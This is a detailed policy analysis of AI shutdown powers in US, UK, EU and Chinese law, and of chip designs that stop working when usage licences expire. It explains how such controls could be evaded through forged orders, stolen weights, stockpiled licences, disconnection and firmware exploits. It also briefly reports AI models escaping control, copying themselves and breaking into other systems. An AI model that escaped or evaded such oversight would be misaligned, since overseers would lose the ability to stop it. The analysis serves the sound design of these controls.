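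Companies must confirm to the Secretary that they have carried out an order, which would eventually expose a forgery, but only after the model had stopped. CISA could reduce the risk by signing its orders digitally and giving companies its public key in advance. Such a rule would fit in the voluntary shutdown standards that the bill requires CISA to publish within 180 days of enactment.

An order takes effect at once. The company must act "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and activity records, and tell operators and users how the order affects them. CISA then checks that the model has stopped, through an audit, remote data or an on-site inspection. Keeping the weights lets investigators study what went wrong and lets the company restart the model later. But a thief could still steal the weights, or an employee who opposes the shutdown could use them to restart the model.

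The bill contains no procedure for ending an order. It sets no expiry date and no standard that a company must meet before it can switch the model back on. Unless the Secretary lifts the order, the company has to challenge it.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request does not suspend the order. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. If the company uses all 48 hours, its model could be off for a week before the request is decided. The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order. Appeals courts can ordinarily suspend an agency's order while they consider a challenge, and the bill does not remove that power. The bill gives customers no right of appeal, even if a hospital or bank depends on the model.

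Fines run up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations, such as failing to maintain an off-switch. A company that only just met the revenue condition would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the maximum fine would be roughly 15 times that amount. A company earning $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, could pay the maximum fine, keep a disputed model running and still come out ahead. CISA must also give notice and hold a hearing before it can fine anyone, so the fine may deter a company but can't stop a model the same night.

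A court could act faster. The Secretary may refer a case to the Attorney General, who can sue for "appropriate relief" even before a violation occurs. That relief could include an injunction, and anyone who defies one risks contempt of court.

An exception for technical defects could weaken the penalties considerably. The bill does not count a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The exception may be meant for minor lapses, but it does not exclude violations of emergency orders. If a company triggered its off-switch after receiving an order and a software fault kept the model running, the bill, read literally, would impose no fine as long as the company repaired the fault within the 30 days. Companies would then have less reason to test their off-switches in advance.

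Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to enact shutdown powers between the November elections and the new year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The Senate bill and California's second attempt

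Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act. It would require developers of advanced systems to install an emergency off-switch, according to *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill* (Mark, 2026). The House bill and SB 1047 also put the technical duty on developers.

The Express Tribune (2026), in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, reports that Kennedy asked the Senate in September 2026 to advance the bill by unanimous consent. This procedure skips the usual debate and votes, but a single objection blocks it. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026), an opinion piece that sides with Paul, says he cited the bill's risks and the need to understand AI regulation better. His objection doesn't show how the bill would fare in a vote.

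On 18 September 2026, Newsom signed an order that revived part of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) required the state's Government Operations Agency to consult national experts and report by 16 November on whether several changes to state law were technically feasible and likely to work, but it gave no one the power to shut anything down. One proposed change would require a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation checking "on an ongoing basis" that the switch worked. Another would widen the definition of incidents that companies must report to include loss of control.

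The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. It recommends that companies develop independently verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and that the state have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Its expert advisers were Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; Rob Reich of Stanford; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive.

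The state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The federal bill has no such condition, so the Secretary could order a stop while the company was still trying to fix the problem. Letting the company act first makes sense when it is competent and willing, because it knows its own systems best, but could delay the response when the company is slow to admit a problem.

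California's proposals are stricter than the House bill in two other ways. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, instead of the 15 days that current state law and the House bill allow. They would also have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models. The House bill requires them to maintain that ability but provides for an official check only after an emergency order.

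The value of a demonstration depends on the people who judge it. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies that hire them. The report suggests that state officials might assign auditors to companies instead. Independent checking will also take time to set up, since Newsom's order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish criteria for organisations that want to do this work.

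Giving California officials the power to order a shutdown would require legislation. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". A bill would have to settle which official gives the order, how that official proves the order is genuine, how a company can appeal and what the penalty is for refusing. It would also have to address the fact that the state can give orders to the many leading developers headquartered in California, but much of the hardware that runs their models is elsewhere.

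### Powers already in force

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic of 12 June 2026 showed that a government can stop a model without a kill-switch law. The order covered only foreign nationals, but it led to a temporary shutdown for everyone because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, according to the summary of an essay by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein in Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

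Export law could apply to users inside the United States because it treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. Its trigger differed from the House bill's because Commerce did not have to find that an incident had occurred or that the model had escaped anyone's control.

Companies also have fewer ways to challenge such an order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main source of the department's power, exempts the department's decisions from the ordinary rules for court review of federal agencies, though companies can still bring constitutional claims. Wilful violations can lead to fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison, a threat that may persuade an executive more than a corporate fine of $20 million a day.

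Rozenshtein argues that the episode showed the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it or by what standard. The order was also poorly suited to an emergency, because a developer that could check users' nationality would have kept the model running for Americans, and that would not have contained a model that was out of control.

In Texas, the grid operator, ERCOT, can order emergency reductions in electricity use to prevent a wider blackout. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, requires some large data centres to have equipment that allows their supply to be cut when ERCOT gives such an order. The requirement applies to all electricity users that draw 75 megawatts or more and connect to the grid after 2025.

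Unlike the AI bills, this arrangement has equipment in place before the emergency. The order also passes between control rooms that routinely exchange such instructions, so a forged one would be harder to get through. But the law allows a cut only during a shortage of electricity, so an official could not lawfully use it against a dangerous AI system when the grid had power to spare. The cut would probably not stop the computers anyway, because data centres have backup generators.

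### Who decides, what stops and when

In October 2026, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier wrote in the legal publication *Lawfare* that the kill-switch proposals leave the answers to these three questions "dangerously unclear". They also noted public alarm about AI, citing a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in its development.

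Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary alone determines that an incident has occurred, chooses the response, checks compliance and rules on the company's first appeal. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline, and it exempts the nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information requests. Because the bill's triggers include something as broad as an unintended goal, a Secretary could find grounds to act against a company that the administration disliked.

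Supporters can answer that the government already has such power, with fewer rules on its use. Lieu argues that federal officials need "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, and the June order is an example of how they act without them. This is a good argument for a statute, but it does not justify such a loose definition of lost control, which Congress could tighten while keeping the rest of the bill.

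The bill requires the Secretary to give some thought to disruption of critical infrastructure when writing rules on companies' shutdown capabilities, but not when issuing an order. An order must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill does not expressly require it to be proportionate to the harm that the shutdown itself would cause. This gap could matter to a hospital whose records system depends on the model. The bill's list of graduated measures includes moving users to a backup or an earlier version, and a requirement to consider these options before every full shutdown would address much of this concern.

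Some critics think a shutdown mechanism would make matters worse. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imagined AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. The House bill would help little in that situation, because the Secretary would be ordering a company that could no longer comply. Supporters put more weight on what companies would have to do beforehand. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, points out that no law now guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems when something goes wrong.

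Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which also backs the bill, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that allow cars to go fast. Beall predicts that developers with good controls will release products sooner and win customers. That may be true of controls a company designs for its own use, but customers might be less reassured by a switch that a federal official can order the company to use, with a week's wait for an answer to any appeal.

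The bill's supporters also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters favoured requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is evidence that voters support making companies build the switch, but it doesn't show whether they want the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when to use it.

The timing of a shutdown depends on evidence that may be incomplete or disputed. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* notes that the proposals assume someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe and act on it. It asks what evidence would be enough, who has the authority to act and whether anyone has tested the procedure. Regular exercises would help answer all three questions. If CISA and the developers rehearsed a shutdown every few months, from an ambiguous alert to a confirmed stop, they would learn how long each step takes and which officials cannot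 be reached at night.

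## Who may order a shutdown in Britain, the European Union and China

The American bills place shutdown duties mainly on companies that develop or sell models. In 2026 a group of British MPs proposed placing them on companies that run data centres. The European Union's AI Act has no comparable emergency power, but it lets the European Commission take a model off the EU market and requires some AI systems to have a stop control. China's binding rules let regulators suspend public AI services, but its guidance gives less detail on who should stop a system in an emergency.

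### What the British amendment would have done

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill updates the 2018 security rules for essential services and extends them to data centres. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled new clause 12 (NC12) to add a shutdown power. Eleven other Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs backed it. Control AI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, also backed it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

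New clause 12 (NC12), set out in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would allow regulations that empower the Secretary of State to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems that a data centre uses or deploys. ("The Secretary of State" means a senior cabinet minister; British statutes usually do not say which.) Passing NC12 would not have created the power by itself, because ministers would still have had to make the regulations.

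The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- something has compromised the security or operation of one or more relevant computer networks or systems;
- the use or operation of an AI system caused or contributed to this, whether or not the system acted autonomously;
- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

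According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Sobel told the Commons that these risks were defined in line with the high-impact threshold in the government's national risk register. The clause does not mention the register or specify a number of deaths or a sum of money. Regulations could supply figures, but otherwise the minister would have to judge what counts as "large-scale".

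The trigger is also narrower than the campaign for it suggested. Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records Sobel saying on 2 June that the switch would cover the development of superintelligent AI in UK data centres and could be used on evidence that things *will* go wrong. But NC12 requires an existing compromise and covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A laboratory could train a dangerous model in a British data centre and stay outside the clause by not releasing it. For the same reason, the clause might not have covered the research prototype in OpenAI's July breach, even if it had run in London.

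### An order addressed to the building

If ministers made the regulations, they would have to place duties on the operators of data centres used to train, deploy or run AI. Operators would have to:

- have the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown order;
- provide secure channels through which the Secretary of State could send one;
- hold regular emergency exercises, so that they could receive an order safely and act on it;
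- complete a review before restarting, which would include reporting the incident and taking steps to prevent another.

NC12 would place the duty on data-centre operators, who can cut power to a rack even if its tenant has modified the model or stolen it. This differs from a duty on model developers, whose off-switches work only on machines they can reach. In Colgan and colleagues' case of the hacking agent on leased machines, the data-centre operator is the only firm that could act within minutes.

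The secure channel deals with forged orders, which the US House bill leaves to the recipient. NC12 does not specify how to verify who is using the channel, so regulations would have to. Even so, an operator that had practised receiving orders through one channel would have good reason to distrust an order that arrived by email.

NC12 also provides for an operator that refuses. Failing to meet the duties in the regulations would be an offence. Regulations could allow the Secretary of State, or a person the Secretary designates, to close the premises, turn the systems off or take any other action necessary to control the risk if they reasonably believed that an operator had committed this offence, was committing it or might be about to. They would not have to wait for a court order or for a refusal. They would still need to get into the building and know which breakers to open, which they could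 learn during the exercises.

The offence covers the duties in the regulations, such as installing equipment and holding exercises, but NC12 does not expressly make it an offence to disobey the shutdown order. Ministers could close this gap by writing a duty to obey into the regulations.

NC12 does not specify the equipment either. Data centres have backup power, so a working switch would have to cut that too, as an emergency power-off button does, or shut the servers down in software. A remote power-off button would let a minister shut down a data centre whose staff had refused to do so, but anyone who broke into the secure channel could also shut it down.

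Sobel expected minimal costs because only "a handful of data centres" would need to invest, and some already had the equipment. But the text applies to any data centre used for the training, deployment or operation of AI, which could include a large share of commercial sites. Sobel said in the same speech that Greater London alone is Europe's largest data-centre market.

### Checks on the minister

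Within seven days of an order, the Secretary of State would have to send Parliament a report giving the reasons and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The High Court could confirm, vary or cancel the requirements, add new ones or order compensation. Compensation matters to a blameless data-centre company that must switch off paying tenants because of what one of them is running.

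The text gives operators an immediate right to apply to the court only at the enforcement stage, when officials close premises or turn systems off themselves. Sobel said that any operator served with an order would have this right, but one that obeyed at once would have to rely on judicial review, the ordinary procedure for challenging government decisions. It could also find it harder to get compensation than an operator that had resisted.

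NC12 contains no express proportionality test, although Melanie Ward, a Labour MP who spoke for the clause, said that it included proportionality. The clause does not require the minister to weigh the harm that a shutdown would do to hospitals or banks whose systems are in the same building. It also does not specify who would decide that the review after an incident was complete and the data centre could restart.

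### What happened in Parliament

Sobel argued on 2 June that the UK had no "big red button" for a dangerous data centre. In the debate on 16 June he cited the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 as a precedent, and that Act may already provide a slower version of such a power. It lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption to communications, energy supplies or health services. These regulations can prohibit activities and allow the state to requisition property. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. They could probably include an order to shut down a data centre, but nobody would have installed the equipment, set up a channel for sending the order or rehearsed the procedure.

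The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the bill already had a suitable power. Clause 43 lets the Secretary of State give directions to regulated organisations when a compromise of their networks or systems, or the threat of one, creates a national security risk. Narayan's example in Hansard is a direction requiring an organisation "to cease using and isolate an AI model". Narayan called these powers a backstop and invited supporters of NC12 to work with the government on other ways to reduce the risks.

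Clause 43 is broader than NC12 in one respect, because the minister could act on a threat without showing a catastrophic risk. But Narayan's example protects only the organisation that uses the model. If a hospital isolates an AI system, the servers that run it can keep serving other customers. As Narayan described it, the power also depends on a compromise of the organisation's *own* systems. A data centre whose tenant was attacking other people's networks might have no compromised systems, in which case the minister would have to argue that hosting the attacker was enough.

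The two powers also differ in how much Parliament would learn. The Secretary of State must lay copies of clause 43 directions before Parliament, with an exception for national security. NC12's seven-day report has no such exception. In committee, the shadow minister, Ben Spencer, asked for confirmation that some parliamentary mechanism could scrutinise even redacted clause 43 directions, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

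Sobel did not push NC12 to a vote, so the Commons never decided on the shutdown power itself. The Commons voted on three other amendments that day, rejected all of them and passed the bill without a division, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records.

### The Lords version and the government's refusal

Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron revived the proposal in the House of Lords. Their version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), extends the duties to AI providers, defined as anyone who makes an AI system available in the UK to a substantial number of people or to essential services. Providers would need their own shutdown equipment and secure channel, and would have to hold exercises and complete a review before restarting. The Secretary of State could send an order to the provider,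 the data centre or both, which would help if one of them was unreachable or unwilling.

Their version also sets a penalty of up to two years in prison for failing to meet the duties. It partly closes the gap for unreleased models, because an emergency can arise from any AI system "operating from data centres". The minister could respond by shutting down the data centre, although an order aimed at the AI system alone would still require the system to be in wide use. The amendment still requires a compromise to have already occurred, so it would not cover a model that had only shown dangerous abilities.

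Because of a redrafting error, the duty to give operators written notice and tell them of their right to go to court now refers to the subsection on prison terms instead of the one on closing premises. Parliament could easily correct the error, but it makes the main protection for operators unclear.

Kidron separately proposed "red lines" for AI products that count as "relevant digital services" under the security rules. Before release, the government's AI Security Institute would have to approve each product as incapable of evading human oversight or shutdown, among other things. This would be a strict test, because an evaluator can hardly prove that a model would never resist shutdown, although an experiment can show that it did. In another amendment, Kidron asks whether the bill's definition of these services includes large language models and chatbots at all. The answer also affects who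 can receive directions under clause 43, because the government can send them only to organisations that the rules cover.

In September the government rejected the kill switch. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a BBC report in which the Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking access in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing the same models elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that such a switch would do little to protect people in Britain from superintelligent systems built in the United States. The BBC judged the proposal unlikely to become law because the government opposed it.

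This objection is right about servers abroad. A British minister cannot turn off servers in Virginia, and cutting off British users would not stop a system there from attacking British networks. But NC12 was mainly about machines in Britain. If an agent in a London data centre were breaking into hospital computer systems, the existence of other data centres abroad would be a poor reason to leave that one running. The objection is stronger for an agent that could copy itself abroad before the order arrived. Critics also doubted that a switch would be enough. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the argument that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

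The government then tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a new government clause that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Any shutdown order would depend on recognising a dangerous system, and such powers could help the government do so sooner.

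### The European Union: withdrawal from the market

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may ask a provider to:

- comply with the Act's duties for these models;
- reduce a risk, if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about large-scale harm in the EU;
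- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The Act calls these measures requests, but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting a measure, and can make any commitments the provider offers during it legally binding.

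These powers regulate what a company may supply, and the Act sets no emergency timetable for using them. Withdrawal prevents further supply. Recall comes closer to a shutdown, because the Act defines recall of an AI system to include disabling its use by those who already have it. But a provider could satisfy the Commission by refusing to serve customers in the EU while still running the model on the same machines for everyone else. Article 93 does not require a provider to maintain an off-switch and places no duty on data-centre operators.

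Unreleased models may also fall outside the rules, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although testing in real-world conditions is not excluded. An escape like the one at OpenAI would therefore raise the same dispute as under the US House bill, over whether the episode was still a test. The Commission could also argue that the provider's duties for its released models covered the risk.

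Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a stop control for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. The provider must design the system so that the people who oversee it can, as appropriate and proportionate, interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In a hospital, this might be a clinician who can halt one diagnostic tool. Article 14 does not give government officials access to the stop control.

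The words "in a safe state" mean that a designer has to plan for what happens after the stop, which data-centre shutdown proposals tend to neglect. A robot arm that loses power while holding a patient, for example, may be more dangerous than one that keeps moving. NC12 has no equivalent requirement for the services that depend on a data centre.

If a high-risk system proves dangerous, the organisation using it must suspend it and tell the provider and the national regulator. The regulator can order a correction, a withdrawal or a recall, with a deadline of no more than 15 working days. That is far too long for an agent that is copying itself, though it may be quick for a defective product. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated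 products.

### China: duties on service providers

China's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology, state most directly that humans should have the right to suspend an AI system's operation at any time. They do not specify whether "humans" means users, operators or officials, or who holds this right on the public's behalf. A later article of the norms asks suppliers to prepare emergency plans and be ready to help "relevant entities" intervene in AI systems according to law, but does not identify those entities. The norms are guidance and carry no penalties of their own.

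The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, is also voluntary but more specific about responsibility. It advises organisations that use AI in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, to be able to switch quickly to manual or traditional systems after an accident. The aim is to keep services running without the AI, which complements an off-switch because a power company that can run its network by hand has less reason to resist an order to stop the AI.

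The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies, set binding duties for providers. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a user is breaking the law with the service, the provider must take measures such as warning the user, limiting functions, or suspending or ending their access. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the circumstances are serious, the authorities can order it to suspend the service.

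The measures assign that power to the "relevant competent departments". They give several agencies supervisory roles, including those for cyberspace, industry and public security, but do not specify which would act first in an emergency. They cover only services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude research and development that has not reached the public, so they would not apply to a model that escaped from a laboratory. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the cyberspace administration can tell other bodies to take technical measures, which in practice means blocking access from China.

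China's Cybersecurity Law allows authorities to temporarily restrict network communications in a particular area to deal with a major security incident, if the State Council, China's cabinet, decides on or approves the restriction. This could isolate a data centre but would not stop its computers.

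## Usage licences that expire: stopping a chip by withholding permission

Every legal power described so far depends on ordering someone to act. If a chip is stolen or smuggled, the authorities may not know which building it is in, and then they have no operator, carrier or utility to order. They also cannot send a message to the chip itself if its new holder keeps it off the internet in a room that blocks radio signals. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives this as the reason for building a dead man's switch into the chip instead of relying on a stop command.

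With this design, a holder who wants the machines on will help deliver each usage licence instead of blocking messages. The licence is a small file that someone can email to the site or carry in on a drive. Researchers often call the scheme "offline licensing" because the chip does not need a permanent internet connection.

### The exchange between chip and authoriser

Petrie's 2025 design puts the checks in circuits inside the chip. The exchange runs as follows.

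1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero.
2. The chip generates a nonce, and the holder passes this number to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves further use, it signs a usage licence that is valid only for that nonce and returns it.
4. The chip verifies the signature with the public key built into it. If the signature and the nonce are both correct, it adds a specified amount to the allowance.
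5. Each operation the chip performs reduces the allowance by one.
6. At zero the chip stops working until it receives another valid licence.

At any moment, then,

allowance = amounts licensed since power-on − operations performed since power-on

Because of the signature and the nonce, nobody has to trust the people or networks that carry the messages. Petrie estimates that with 128-bit nonces, the chance of a new request matching an old licence is about 1 in 10²⁵, even after 36 trillion licences.

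Thieves have to unplug a server to take it away, and its chips then lose any remaining allowance because they restart from zero. But a government that occupies a data centre can leave the power on and use the chips until their allowances run out.

The same rule could also stop working chips from restarting after a storm that cuts both a site's power and its network. Petrie suggests preparing other ways to deliver licences in such cases, including satellite links and couriers with storage devices.

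Designers also have to choose what happens when a licence runs out. Petrie's chip halts. In a RAND design that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance, which would let staff run diagnostics. But a cluster of 100,000 such chips would in theory keep the arithmetic capacity of 1,000 unrestricted ones. That is too little to continue a leading training run but could be enough to run a finished model slowly.

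### A firmware version for existing chips

New circuits take years to design and manufacture. CNAS suggested in January 2024 that chip makers could begin with a firmware update for exported chips and add stronger physical protection in later generations. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) then worked out a minimal version of this approach in detail.

In the firmware design, a usage licence contains the identity of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a little under seven days on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

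This version does not normally use a nonce. Instead, the chip remembers the highest licence number it has used and rejects any licence whose number is not higher. An owner can therefore collect several licences in advance and load them without contacting anyone. The chip needs three security features for this to work:

- **Firmware verification.** The chip starts only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature.
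- **Protection against reverting to old firmware.** A counter that can only go up records the oldest version the chip will accept. Without it, the holder could load a genuine version from before licensing began.
- **Secure non-volatile memory.** This memory keeps its contents without power, and the holder cannot easily rewrite it. It stores the chip's identity and the record of used licences, so that one licence cannot run a chip forever or unlock thousands of chips.

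Petrie argues that Nvidia's H100 appears to have firmware verification, rollback protection and secure memory. Nvidia's product brief lists the first two. Petrie infers the third because the chip must store the minimum firmware version where an attacker cannot change it.

The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much of that memory is free. The chip would most naturally keep the record in tiny fuses that can each be burned only once, and Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds may be unused. If each licence burns one fuse, 100 fuses spread over five years allow one licence every 18 days. Restarts would use up the fuses faster, since the chip loses the rest of its current licence when it powers off. An H100 might therefore need licences that last for weeks, so it could keep running for weeks after new licences were withheld.

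If the memory is too small to hold a record of old licences, the chip can instead send a new request containing random data each time it starts, much as in the 2025 design. It then does not need the record, but it cannot start without an answer from the authoriser.

Petrie acknowledges that the firmware version is vulnerable to physical attack. Someone with the right equipment might tamper with the count of clock cycles or with the mechanism that halts the chip. Comparing several counters would make this harder. The main protection is cost, since a delicate alteration that works on one chip in a laboratory may be impractical on thousands.

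A flaw in the firmware would be easier to exploit on many chips. If the manufacturer signs and releases a version with a security hole, any chip that still accepts that version remains exposed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* reports that a firmware exploit removed a speed limit from three generations of gaming chips.

The update also has to reach the chips. For chips already sold, Petrie suggests that governments could require owners to install it, or that owners who refuse could lose their warranty or favourable treatment in future export decisions. These measures might persuade a cloud company that plans to buy more chips, but not a smuggler who already has working ones, so the firmware version would be most effective on chips that leave the factory with it installed.

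### What chip makers have built

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six months, with deployment possible within a year. Petrie based this estimate on public documents, without access to details of the chips' internal workings. No chip maker appears to have built or tested the design since then.

Weaker forms of expiring permission are already on the market. Nvidia sells software that lets several virtual machines share a GPU, and each virtual machine needs a licence. According to Nvidia's *Licensing*, a machine that starts without one runs normally for 20 minutes and then drops to an idle level of computing performance. A licensed machine that loses contact with its licence server also slows down after a grace period. Both recover once they get a valid licence. For sites cut off from the internet, Nvidia offers a local licence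 server, which staff load by hand with licences downloaded elsewhere.

This product shows that customers can tolerate renewals, grace periods and recovery. It provides little evidence about security against a hostile holder, because the checks run in software and the customers are businesses that could be sued for evading them.

Intel On Demand came closer to licensing the hardware, and several of the chip proposals cite it as a precedent. Buyers of Intel's server processors could pay, either once or according to use, to switch on features already built into the chip. Intel has apparently abandoned it. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that the company archived the supporting code in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. Critics had objected to paying twice for the same hardware. Chip buyers would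 probably object more strongly to a licence that can stop the whole chip, unless it came with something they wanted, such as permission to buy chips that export rules would otherwise deny them.

Nvidia has recently focused on locating chips. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It could give an authoriser good grounds for refusing to renew a licence, but the announcement does not include a licence that needs renewing.

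### How long a licence should last

A chip cannot distinguish a withheld renewal from one lost in transit, so a licence long enough to keep it running through a network failure also delays a deliberate shutdown.

Suppose that each renewal restores a chip's allowance to a length of time L, and that the chip renews when R remains. Suppose also that the chips run constantly and that their renewal times are evenly spread. When the authoriser begins to refuse, a chip that was about to renew has R left and a chip that has just renewed has L left. The others fall in between, so

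average time to stop = (R + L) / 2

An outage no longer than R stops no chips, because even a chip that was about to renew can run that long without renewing. The table gives the results for three licence lengths.

| Licence length (L) | Renewed with (R) left | First chips stop after | Average | Last chips stop after | Longest harmless outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2 days | 2 days | 4.5 days | 7 days | 2 days |
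| 1 day | 6 hours | 6 hours | 15 hours | 24 hours | 6 hours |
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 37.5 minutes | 1 hour | 15 minutes |

If an outage lasts longer than R but less than L, the share of chips it stops is

(length of outage − R) / (L − R)

A three-day outage would stop a fifth of the chips if licences lasted seven days, and all of them if licences lasted one day. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that there is time to restore communication by another route.

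Different kinds of AI work would fail at different points, so the average can be misleading. In the seven-day case, a training run that depends on thousands of chips working in step would break down after two days, when the first chips stopped. Its operator could restart it on the remaining chips, but would have fewer of them each day. A finished model that needs only a handful of chips could run for the full seven days on those whose licences expire last.

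Shorter licences also have to be renewed more often. In a cluster of 100,000 chips with seven-day licences, each chip renews every five days, so the authoriser signs 20,000 licences a day. With one-day licences it signs about 133,000. Computers can easily handle either number. Renewal is harder at sites that keep their machines off the internet for security, because someone would have to carry requests and licences in and out every day. O'Gara and colleagues say more research is needed on how large each allowance should be and how to check licences across hundreds of thousands of chips.

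Owners can delay a shutdown by stockpiling licences. In the firmware design, an owner with four unused seven-day licences can run a chip for four more weeks after the authoriser stops issuing them. Petrie proposes that the authoriser issue more licences only after receiving attestation, a signed report from the chip, that the owner has used the previous ones. Under the firmware design, however, chips should also keep a few spare licences to avoid interruptions, and each spare delays a deliberate stop by as long as it protects against an outage.

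Even a one-day licence is slow in a fast emergency. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems over about two days in July 2026. If an authoriser had begun refusing seven-day licences when the break-in started, the first chips would have stopped at about the time the break-in ended. Hourly licences would have stopped chips sooner, but any network fault longer than 15 minutes would then begin to shut down healthy machines.

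Connected machines therefore need a fast stop command as well. A chip could accept a signed command that sets its allowance to zero within seconds, while the authoriser refuses new licences so that nobody can restart it. A holder could block the command by disconnecting the machines from the network, but they would then run for at most the licence period L, plus the time covered by any stockpiled licences. The authoriser can then issue licences that last for days, because it relies on expiry only for chips the command did not reach.

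### Counting time or counting computation

These calculations express an allowance as a length of time, but a chip can measure its use in other ways. O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on earlier RAND work, list calendar time, running time, energy, arithmetic operations and data moved, among other measures. Many modern GPUs already track several of these.

A licence that expires on a calendar date gives the authoriser the most certainty, because it ends on that date however the holder uses the chip. But the chip then needs a clock that the holder cannot stop or set back. It is easier to count events inside the chip as it works.

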